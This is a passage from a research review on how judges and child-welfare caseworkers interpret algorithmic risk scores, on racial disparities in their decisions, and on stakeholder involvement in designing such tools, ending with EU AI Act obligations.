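The tool gives low-risk and high-risk defendants the same two words, so a judge could take them as a warning about a black defendant and as a reason for leniency toward a white one. One judge told Pruss that people know the words come from a risk tool and may wonder how dangerous the defendant is. Pruss did not test whether judges read the words differently by race, and so few judges read them at all that this can't have affected many sentences.

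Pruss concludes that risk tools use scarce resources without proven benefits, which she sees as an argument for abolishing them. Her evidence that this tool failed is convincing. But it is of little use for judging tools that do show judges a score, and in Utah a report with a score clearly changed decisions.

### Judges who cite the score when it helps

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts and interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors for context. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes.

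Whether the judges relied on a risk score depended on how much time they had, what they thought the law required and how the decision would look in public. One judge said that a high score made him search the file for the reason behind it. But when he was in a hurry, he would open the file, see the number and treat the case as one less thing to worry about.

Another judge described setting aside a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. The judge ordered detention because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not take into account. Both decisions are defensible because they relied on information that a score leaves out or handles badly. A third judge gave less defensible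 advice, which was to listen to the tool when you are going to release the person anyway and otherwise to be ready to depart from it.

Judges also feared news coverage if someone they released later hurt somebody, and saw no similar penalty for jailing a person who would have been harmless. One admitted using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", such as setting bond for someone the victim wanted locked up. These accounts give some first-hand support to Albright's theory that recommendations protect judges from blame.

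Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, but the cases of the 62-year-old and the reluctant victim both involve leniency. The study did not systematically measure how citing a score affected release, so it can't show which use is more common or whether that varies with the defendant's race. But this selective use could easily hide unequal treatment, because a judge who can either cite a score or explain it away has an acceptable reason for almost any decision.

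Other people also affect what a judge does with a score. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight jurisdictions and reports that pretrial officers, like judges, can override the tool. Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, argues that research on individual judges neglects the laws and procedures that limit how judges can act on a score. In one of Esthappan's four counties, judges hardly knew the officers who prepared the scores and were more sceptical of them. These differences between courts could contribute to a racial gap, as they seem to have in Kentucky.

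### What child-protection teams say to each other

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to tell a researcher. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues instead analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. They could see a foster-care risk score from 1 to 20, like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial, for a randomly chosen subset of the reports.

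The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history and the new allegation, reached a provisional decision and only then opened the score. When the score was very high or very low and matched their decision, they said something like "makes sense" and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team.

Scores in the middle frustrated the workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another considered such scores useless. As in Grimon and Mills's trial, the teams discussed only the score, not the percentage on the same screen, which would have made a 12 easier to interpret. One judge in Esthappan's study likewise found scores helpful only when they were "really high or really low".

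When a score contradicted them, workers usually explained the difference instead of reconsidering. They gave three kinds of reason:

- the tool relied too much on the past, so it overrated families with long histories and underrated those with none
- it gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking
- it lacked context, for example that the family was already seeing a social worker

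One team took no action on a report with a score of 19 because the recorded problems were old and the agency had already investigated them.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed a decision. In both, a team was going to drop a report but acted on it because the score was high (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Across the reports, they found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate (p = 0.72). This doesn't rule out an influence, because the margin of error is wide. A score 10 points higher could go with anything from about a third of the odds of investigation to nearly double the odds. The result does suggest that the teams and the tool were measuring different things, since two good measures of the same risk should agree more often than not, even if neither influences the other.

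The teams in these meetings made a judgement before seeing the score, which was the order that worked best in Green and Chen's experiment. Online workers in that experiment still moved toward the score, but the Douglas County teams hardly did. Professionals who have just debated a case and reached agreement may be less willing to change their judgement than a person who has entered a number in a form. A court that adopts this order to reduce bias should therefore check that judges still use the score.

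The transcripts come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. The study did not compare how teams talked about families of different races.

### Confirmation bias or reasonable doubt?

Some of the workers' doubts were correct. The tool did not use the current allegation, as they had been told in training. Other doubts rested on a mistake. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this tool did not use criminal records. A team that dismisses a high score because it attributes the score to a parent's conviction is therefore relying on a plausible but wrong explanation.

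The best evidence of confirmation bias is that nobody questioned a score that agreed with the team. A tool that ignores the current allegation has that flaw even when the team agrees with its score. An innocent explanation is that busy people don't examine a number that won't change their decision. Either way, if the team and the tool have both relied on the same misleading old record, nobody will look for the error.

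An experiment could distinguish principled doubt about old records from confirmation bias. Researchers could give teams the files of closed cases, showing some teams a score of 4 and others a score of 17 for the same family. Teams with a principled doubt would discount either score, while teams with confirmation bias would object to the old records only when they disliked the score. Researchers could also test for social bias by varying the family's race and checking whether teams excuse old records equally often for each group.

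Data on outcomes would also help. If the team dismissed some children's high scores and those children later came to less harm than others with the same score, the team knew something useful. This comparison is difficult because an investigation can prevent harm or lead to foster care.

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created a version of the first test by causing the county's child-protection tool to display some incorrect scores. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe an earlier study of that period, which found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. If staff had rejected scores only out of stubbornness, they would have rejected right and wrong ones equally often, so at least some of their doubt was informed.

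### Departures that narrowed a racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same Allegheny tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A caseworker takes the call, gathers information, runs the tool and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor then decides whether to investigate. Cheng and colleagues compared the actual decisions from 2016 to 2018 with those the county would have made if it had relied on the tool alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

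The original study found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children for the tool alone and 9 points for workers using it. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) revised the figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the share of children in each group whose cases were investigated, or would have been if the tool had decided alone.

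| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, only children it flags for mandatory investigation | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The cut-off of 15 makes the tool look somewhat worse, because it would have sent many more children to investigation than the workers did. But the last row uses a much stricter cut-off and still shows a larger gap than the workers' decisions, so the finding that the tool alone would have been more unequal seems well supported.

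Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021 to learn how workers had narrowed the gap. Staff said they considered the whole case and treated the score as one piece of information. Most thought the tool overestimated the risk for families with long records in public systems. One pointed out that parents with private insurance see private therapists, whose records the county doesn't have. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by one of the researchers, quotes a worker who thought a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

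The Douglas County teams made the same objection to old records. In Allegheny, acting on it would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended that, because Black families appear more often in public records. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers did consider race, to allow for people reporting Black families too readily. Several staff also thought discussing cases with colleagues helped limit individual bias.

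These reasons are plausible, but they come from interviews three to five years after the decisions. The researchers had also shown staff figures on the racial gap before asking how they tried to be fair, which may have encouraged flattering explanations. A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, since some of the gap may reflect real differences in danger to children. Cheng and colleagues first reported that the tool was more accurate than the workers, but Stapleton and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after new data reversed the result.

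The table also shows that the workers' gap was almost the same before they had the tool, so they may have narrowed the tool's gap largely by continuing to decide as they always had. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-alone comparison is theoretical, because the county never meant to use the tool without people. They compared decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, and found that the racial gap fell by 3.3 points from about 11. They also calculated the scores that earlier referrals would have received. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were about 6 points more likely to lead to investigation than others with the same score, and the tool roughly halved that difference.

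Most of the improvement came from cases with high scores, which the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. This suggests that limiting discretion helped, whereas Cheng and colleagues emphasise the benefits of discretion. Both could be right if people using the tool were more even-handed than either people or the tool alone. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool. Their estimate assumes that the gap would not have narrowed without it, though they found no sign that the gap was narrowing beforehand.

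### Why discretion might help in one place and harm in another

If officials simply blended a tool's advice with their old habits, the racial gap in their decisions should fall between the tool's gap and their own earlier gap. The corrected Allegheny data roughly fit this pattern, because the tool was more unequal than the workers and ignoring it kept the gap small. Kentucky's bail records do not fit, because the racial gap in Albright's 2024 draft was larger than it was before the law and larger than it would have been if judges had followed every recommendation.

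Researchers have suggested several features of a workplace that might explain such differences, but no study has tested these hypotheses by varying the features while keeping the tool and the population the same.

Officials differ in how much time they have to decide. A Kentucky judge decides by phone within minutes, while a Douglas County team has several people and 12 minutes. More time lets officials find relevant facts, but also build a better argument for what they already believed.

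Information may matter more. Allegheny's staff knew how records come to exist, for instance that poor families leave more of them, which gave them a reason to correct the score in a particular direction. A judge who has only a police account and a name has less information for correcting a score and may rely more on a stereotype. However, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that senior staff on a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior staff to send a case for investigation, even with the same score and similar facts.

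Accountability is a less convincing explanation than it first appears, because bail judges and child-protection workers both fear blame, judges for a release that goes wrong and workers for a child they failed to protect. Both of the changed decisions in Douglas County were toward intervention. The difference may lie in who reviews the decision. An Allegheny supervisor reads each case before making the final decision, while a bail judge's mistakes may become known only through a newspaper.

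Shared decisions could limit one person's bias, as Allegheny staff believed, and Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. But colleagues can also share a bias, and the Douglas County teams quickly agreed on reasons why a score was wrong.

Child protection may also differ from the courts in ways that have little to do with discretion. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) found no evidence that a risk score widened racial disparities in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw the score alongside the usual records. Across 121 counties in eight states, Eiermann (2024) found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed cases of maltreatment by about 1%, mainly among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children. A court could test whether shared decisions explain part of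 the difference between child protection and the courts. It could send a random half of its judges' proposed overrides to a second judge before they take effect, then compare the racial gap in the two halves.

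## What involving stakeholders in design can change, and what it has achieved

Before a court starts using a risk tool, it can decide what words appear on the screen, where to set the cut-off for "high risk", which facts to print beside the score, and whether a second judge must approve an override. Design-time stakeholder engagement means involving the people who will use the tool, or whom it will score, in these decisions. The hope is that a judge or a former defendant will notice a likely misreading that a statistician would miss.

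No study has yet shown that involving stakeholders in design makes officials interpret the same score more consistently across groups. There is better evidence that participants can change the tool itself. In Pennsylvania, they changed one so much that judges had very little left to interpret.

### The choices open before launch

The people with a stake in a court's risk tool include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, the pretrial or probation staff who fill in the form, people such tools have scored, and residents of neighbourhoods where police make many arrests. They see different parts of the process. Pretrial staff know which answers on the form are guesses. Defence lawyers hear how prosecutors use a score in plea negotiations, and this information is not in sentencing records.

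People who have missed a court date can explain why, which matters when choosing what a risk tool should predict. Some people flee and others have no transport or childcare, but a tool that predicts missed court dates usually counts all of these absences. A judge who reads that a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court has to guess why. If the judge imagines flight for one defendant and an unreliable bus for another, a stereotype can affect the decision even though the scores are the same. A tool that predicted only flight would leave less to guess, but flight is rarer and harder to predict, and somebody would have to record why each person stayed away.

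Broad risk labels also leave room for a judge's prior beliefs. Suppose "moderate" covers every risk from 15% to 40%, and a judge's prior estimates are 20% for defendant A and 35% for defendant B. Both estimates fit the label, so it gives the judge no reason to change either. If the screen instead shows 25% for both defendants, and the judge averages that number with each prior estimate, the estimates become 22.5% and 30%, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5.

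The people who agree on a cut-off may not control it later. The ACLU of Florida's *What If Algorithms Worked for Accused People, Instead of Against Them?* describes how the federal Bureau of Prisons changed the cut-offs on its own tool during the pandemic, which reduced the number of medically vulnerable prisoners eligible for release. A committee that negotiates a cut-off should therefore also decide who may change it.

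Designers must also decide whether the tool will recommend an action. A recommendation can protect judges from blame, as Albright argues it did in Kentucky, but they may follow it unequally if they expect less protection when releasing some defendants. Leaving out the recommendation avoids this problem but gives up the extra leniency that Kentucky's law produced. Softer wording involves a similar trade-off, since the flags in Adam and colleagues' experiment reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. Virginia's designers chose to recommend only leniency, and judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason for harsher sentences. A committee considering a one-sided recommendation should therefore consider how judges will treat people who don't receive it.

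Court clerks can point out practical problems that a researcher may not know about. For example, Green and Chen got the best results by asking for a provisional view before showing the score, but this can't work with judges if the clerk always puts the risk report at the front of the file.

Rules on overrides affect what a court can learn afterwards. Kentucky accepted reasons as short as "flight risk", which nobody can check. A form that asks for specific facts, such as a steady job or a threat to a witness, would let researchers see whether judges accept the same fact as a reason for leniency in both groups. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote in a policy brief that the effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how judges use them", so the rules for using a score should be designed as carefully as the formula.

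A court also has to plan group-by-group monitoring before launch, because it can't collect a baseline later. One inexpensive method is to compute scores for several months without showing them to anyone. Researchers could then compare how judges treated black and white defendants with the same score before and after judges could see the scores. Kentucky's records allowed something close to this comparison only because the state happened to introduce its scores years before its recommendations.

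The most basic choice is whether to build the tool at all. Ben Green told Justin Hendrix in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026) that he had helped Memphis predict which properties needed investment, but the city had no money to act on the predictions. A shortage of alternatives to prison similarly limited Virginia's sentencing tool.

### Finding out how people read a score

Interviews are a sensible first step, and they work better when the researcher asks about a particular case rather than for opinions. The researcher can ask a judge to describe the last time a score surprised them, then show the judge a draft of the new report and ask what it means.

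A few interviews can reveal a common misreading. If one judge in five would take a COMPAS score of 8 to mean an 80% chance of reoffending, the chance that at least one of ten judges makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But ten interviews would provide almost no evidence about whether judges read the score differently depending on the defendant's race, because that requires comparing many decisions.

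People with experience of prison can also improve the questions researchers ask. Before interviewing Pennsylvania judges, Pruss hired two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, one of whom had been in prison, and paid them $40 an hour. They helped decide what the research would cover and commented on a draft of the interview guide. One worried that the tool would make judges ignore a defendant's humanity and circumstances. Pruss added questions about the judges' concerns, and the consultant's worry turned out to be the most common concern among the judges.

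In a co-design workshop, participants help write the plan instead of commenting on a finished one. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) used this method in *The Situate AI Guidebook* to produce questions for agencies to discuss before they build or adopt an AI tool. They worked with 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 community advocates, mostly in individual sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Each person suggested questions before seeing anyone else's, to avoid being influenced by them, and then commented on the growing list.

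The final list has 132 questions: 52 on the tool's goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal issues, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency will run the tool. They include what new problems a tool might create even if it worked perfectly, and how frontline workers might respond to it.

Kawakami and colleagues propose using the list in four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and decides who should attend.
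2. The group discusses a short selection of questions, and the facilitator records disagreements and missing information.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main counter-arguments and any follow-up work.
4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, opens an online forum for anonymous comments and says how it will respond.

The group does not have to reach a consensus, because participants thought that would be impractical, so the written record matters more. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a similar framework for policymakers, calls for a document that sets out the limits of the discussion, lists who is taking part and why, and logs the arguments and counter-arguments. Outsiders can use the log to check whether the agency answered an objection or dropped it.

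A court would need to add to the guidebook before using it to prevent unequal readings. One of its sample questions on fairness is whether children with similar profiles receive similar predictions regardless of race. A court would also have to ask whether people with similar predictions receive similar decisions. There is also no evidence yet that the process leads to better tools. The agencies that helped write the guidebook planned to try it out, and Kawakami and colleagues describe the first version on its website as a work in progress.

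### Testing a display on matched cases

Stakeholders may suggest in discussion that a percentage will produce fairer decisions than a label, but a court can check this only by comparing decisions. It could prepare pairs of realistic case files that differ only in signs of the defendant's race, such as a name, and two versions of the risk report, one with a percentage and one with a label. Each judge would see only one version of any case and make a decision, ideally after estimating the risk.

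With two groups and two displays, there are four combinations. These invented results show the percentage of defendants detained in each:

| Display | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 56% | 46% | 10 |
| Percentage | 50% | 48% | 2 |

The percentage display reduces the racial gap by 8 points. Statisticians call this change an interaction between display and group. Measuring it takes a lot of data because the estimate combines the random error in all four detention rates.

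When rates are near 50%, the standard error of one rate is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of decisions in each cell. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large, or 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. So if δ is the size of the interaction:

decisions per cell = (2.8 / δ)²

For an 8-point interaction, this gives (2.8/0.08)², or 1,225 decisions per cell and 4,900 in all. Detecting an 8-point racial gap, without testing whether the display changes it, would take only 1,225 decisions in all.

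A test with 340 decisions has 85 in each of its four cells and can reliably detect an interaction only if it is about 30 points or larger. In Skeem and colleagues' experiment on poor and affluent defendants, 340 judges made one decision each. The reversal they found was about 30 points, so the experiment was just large enough to detect it. A court that ran a test of this size would miss a 20-point interaction more than half the time, and could easily launch a harmful display after finding "no significant difference".

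If each judge decides 20 cases, 4,900 decisions would take 245 judges. But the formula assumes that decisions are independent, which they aren't if some judges have a much larger racial gap than others. If half the judges see each display and the gap varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the test needs about 294 judges.

Few courts have 245 judges willing to take part. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and at that rate a researcher would have to approach more than 1,400 to recruit that many. Recruiting at judicial conferences, as Rachlinski and colleagues did, would be more practical, and several states that use the same tool could share the work.

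Testing a display with risk estimates takes fewer people than testing it with yes-or-no decisions, because a number carries more information. If judges' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, 196 answers per cell are enough to detect an 8-point interaction. But a display may change decisions without changing estimates by the same amount, as Green and Chen found with the score itself.

Even a large test has the same limits as other experiments with hypothetical cases. Matched cases are best used to reject bad designs before they affect anyone. The court would still need to monitor real decisions after launch.

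### What participants have changed

Local committees of judges, lawyers and pretrial staff typically write the PSA's table of recommendations, which gives them power over whether following the tool more closely means more cash bail or less.

Nobody knows whether a broader committee would write a table that judges apply more evenly, because the PSA trials did not compare different tables. A court that revises its table could partly answer this by randomly assigning the old and new versions to cases for a few months, then comparing decisions by race.

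Pennsylvania's sentencing tool has a much fuller history of consultation. In April 2018 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published a draft, scheduled three public hearings and expected to adopt the tool on June 14. Opposition delayed adoption by more than a year. The commission revised the draft and held five more hearings in December 2018. WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa faces deluge of criticism* (2018) reports that advocates at one of these hearings still criticised the new version during more than two hours of testimony.

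By August 2019 the commission was on its fifth plan, according to WHYY's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms*. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them very negative, from civil liberties groups, academics and local organisations. Probation officers also objected, because they expected to write many more presentence reports with no extra staff.

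The critics and an outside review by Carnegie Mellon University led to several changes:

| Feature | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | New arrest | New conviction |
| What the judge sees | Risk score and its place in the distribution | "Additional Information" or "NA" |
| Cut-off for high risk | Lower | Higher |
| Separate scale for violent crime | Included | Dropped |
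| Sex as a predictor | Included | Kept, against the reviewers' advice |

The first change addressed bias in the data, because witnesses argued that arrests partly reflect racial profiling. For the second, WHYY reports that the commission stopped giving judges the risk category after advocates raised concerns. This change is the most relevant to unequal reading, because judges can't give a "high risk" label more weight for a black defendant if they never see it.

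But this also removed what might have made the tool useful to judges. Some told Pruss they wanted to see how the assessment worked, and one would have preferred the labels that advocates had opposed. Judges and advocates wanted incompatible things, and the commission's compromise satisfied neither group. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that had commented on two drafts, acknowledged in a joint statement with a New York University law centre that the commission had tried to address the objections.

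The hearings brought out practical problems that a statistical review would probably miss. A presentence report can take 60 days or more, so a recommendation to order one for a low-risk defendant could keep that person in jail longer than the sentence they deserved. The Carnegie Mellon review projected the tool's effects by assuming that judges would always follow it. Judges did not change how often they ordered reports, so the projected effects never appeared.

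The commission had also tested several displays on practitioners years earlier, in the study by Ruback and colleagues. Pennsylvania therefore had both elements of a good pre-launch test, but the display experiment did not vary the defendant's race. There seems to be no published comparison of how judges, after launch, treated black and white defendants with the same result. The commission's list of *Reports and Publications* includes a later revalidation of the tool, but revalidation normally checks whether scores still predict reoffending, not how judges use them.

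Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, commissioned an ethical review of its child-protection tool and held public meetings before adopting it. But Kawakami and colleagues note that the county later faced heavy criticism over bias against Black and disabled people, and they trace the tool's problems partly to a mismatch between its design and workers' needs.

Allegheny is unusual because researchers measured decisions by race afterwards. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap in decisions between Black and other children with the same score roughly halved, but nothing links this change to the consultation. The county introduced the tool, the rules for high scores and the training together, and there was no similar county for comparison that did the same without consulting anyone.

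People who express interest in a tool may still not use it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client was likely to receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in a test the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing.

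In interviews, some lawyers said they distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. Others were reluctant to change how they worked or doubted that the software would help, and ethical questions about its design also reduced trust. Defenders might have raised many of these concerns if they had helped decide what to build. An email from Abrams, published in Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), seems to describe an early stage of the same project. The email invited public defender offices to help test new software, and the blog's author objected to using poor defendants to validate it.

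Other research suggests which problems earlier conversations might have revealed. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 14 public defence practitioners, who mentioned cost, restrictive office rules, risks to confidentiality and poor tools as barriers to using AI. A measure of predictive accuracy would not detect any of these problems.

### Objections to participation

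Critics of participation worry that agencies will consult people without giving them any power. Pennsylvania's law supports this worry. Under Section 2154.7 of Title 42 of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2026), the state's sentencing commission "shall adopt" a sentencing risk tool, so witnesses could argue about the tool's contents, but the commission could not decide against having one. A 2019 bill in the Pennsylvania General Assembly, *HB1799*, would have deleted the requirement, but the requirement is still in the law.

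Timing can have the same effect as a legal mandate. One community advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies often put off involving the public until "the tool is already created". An agency can partly answer this objection by stating at the start which decisions are open and who can stop the project. People can then decide whether taking part is worth their time, for example when only the colour of the risk labels is still open.

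The people who take part may also differ from those the tool affects most. Kawakami and colleagues contacted 19 agencies, heard back from five and worked with four. They could reach only a few frontline workers in those agencies, so they added social work students with field experience. One frontline worker wanted attendance to be compulsory because volunteers would be self-selected and people with marginalised identities might stay away. Some workers preferred to meet first without their managers and then present a joint view.

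Representation is harder to achieve in criminal justice because some of the people with the highest scores are in jail when the meetings take place. Paying participants and holding sessions in jails would help. How much representation matters also depends on the purpose. One person can show that a phrase is confusing, but eleven advocates can't decide for a city how much risk is acceptable.

Judges and caseworkers who help design a tool may bring the same biases that distort how they read its scores. They may also try to protect their own discretion. One Pennsylvania judge told Pruss that judges were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". If the judges who most want to ignore a score write the override rules, those rules are likely to be loose.

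The best reply is to let judges propose displays and then test them in experiments with matched cases. Such an experiment can show whether a display widens the gap between groups, whatever the judges believe about their own fairness. Ruback and colleagues' experiment showed that even a popular display needs this kind of test.

Some civil-rights groups object to the tool itself. Witnesses in Pennsylvania called it a "racist tool" and objected to any score based on records of unequal policing, however it was worded. Inviting such groups to help with the labels may make the tool look more legitimate without addressing their objection.

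An honest process therefore has to allow the answer "don't build it". Kawakami and colleagues' guidebook begins with the question of whether to build the tool, but the agency's staff discuss it first and the public responds to their report at the final stage. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a review of guides to AI ethics, recommends treating ethics as a matter of collective action and giving more support for working with diverse stakeholders. This could mean funding community groups to write their own assessment before the agency makes a recommendation.

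Opponents of a tool still need to compare it with what officials do without it. In the Colorado child-protection trial, the racial gap among low-scoring children was larger when teams had no score, although that estimate is based on few Black children. A court that rejects a tool because of bias in its data still has its judges' own biases, and it may have no score to measure them with.

Designers can also change who benefits from a tool. The ACLU worked with universities and the Idaho Justice Project on a model that identifies people at risk of an unusually harsh sentence. Government Technology's *Criminal justice algorithm predicts risk of biased sentencing* explains that the model first estimates the sentence a judge would usually give in a similar case, which could also help defence lawyers find useful comparisons. The designers still had to make policy choices, such as what counts as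 an excessively long sentence. Abrams and colleagues also found that lawyers may not use a tool even when it is intended to help their clients.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to consult are patchy, but Pennsylvania's are fairly strong on procedure. Section 2155 of Title 42 of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2025) requires the sentencing commission to publish a proposed risk tool and hold public hearings 30 to 60 days later, before adopting it. The hearings described above show that such a duty can change a tool's design. But people at a hearing give opinions on the tool without watching a judge use it.

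The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more weight on written assessments. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that help law enforcement authorities assess a person's risk of reoffending. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it starts using most kinds of high-risk system. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple points table like the PSA, because it applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

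Public bodies do not have to consult anyone for this assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says they "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups. ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, called their involvement essential and wanted public consultation on the standard questionnaire for assessments. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory process that agencies could choose to follow.

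The suggestion remained non-binding after an amendment took effect in July 2026. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify the assessment. It also lets agencies refer to work they have already done under data protection law, and it postpones the rules for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone tools will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

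When those rules apply, agencies will have to monitor their systems and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and support, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. The Act mentions automation bias as a risk overseers should be aware of, but not selective adherence, in which an official follows a score for one group and ignores it for another. An official can do this while fully aware of the danger of relying on the score too much.

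Training duties have weakened. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff understood AI well enough for their work. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 now requires them to "take measures to support" that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level. A court could probably comply by running a short course, even if its judges still mistook a rank for a percentage.

The amendment's new Article 4a is the part most relevant to unequal readings. An agency needs data on race or ethnic origin to find out whether its officials treat equal scores differently, but European law normally restricts the use of such data. Article 4a lets agencies that use high-risk systems process these data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Regulation states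 that bias can come from an agency's own actions as well as from the software, but also that this provision does not require agencies to look for it. Each agency therefore decides whether to check its own officials.
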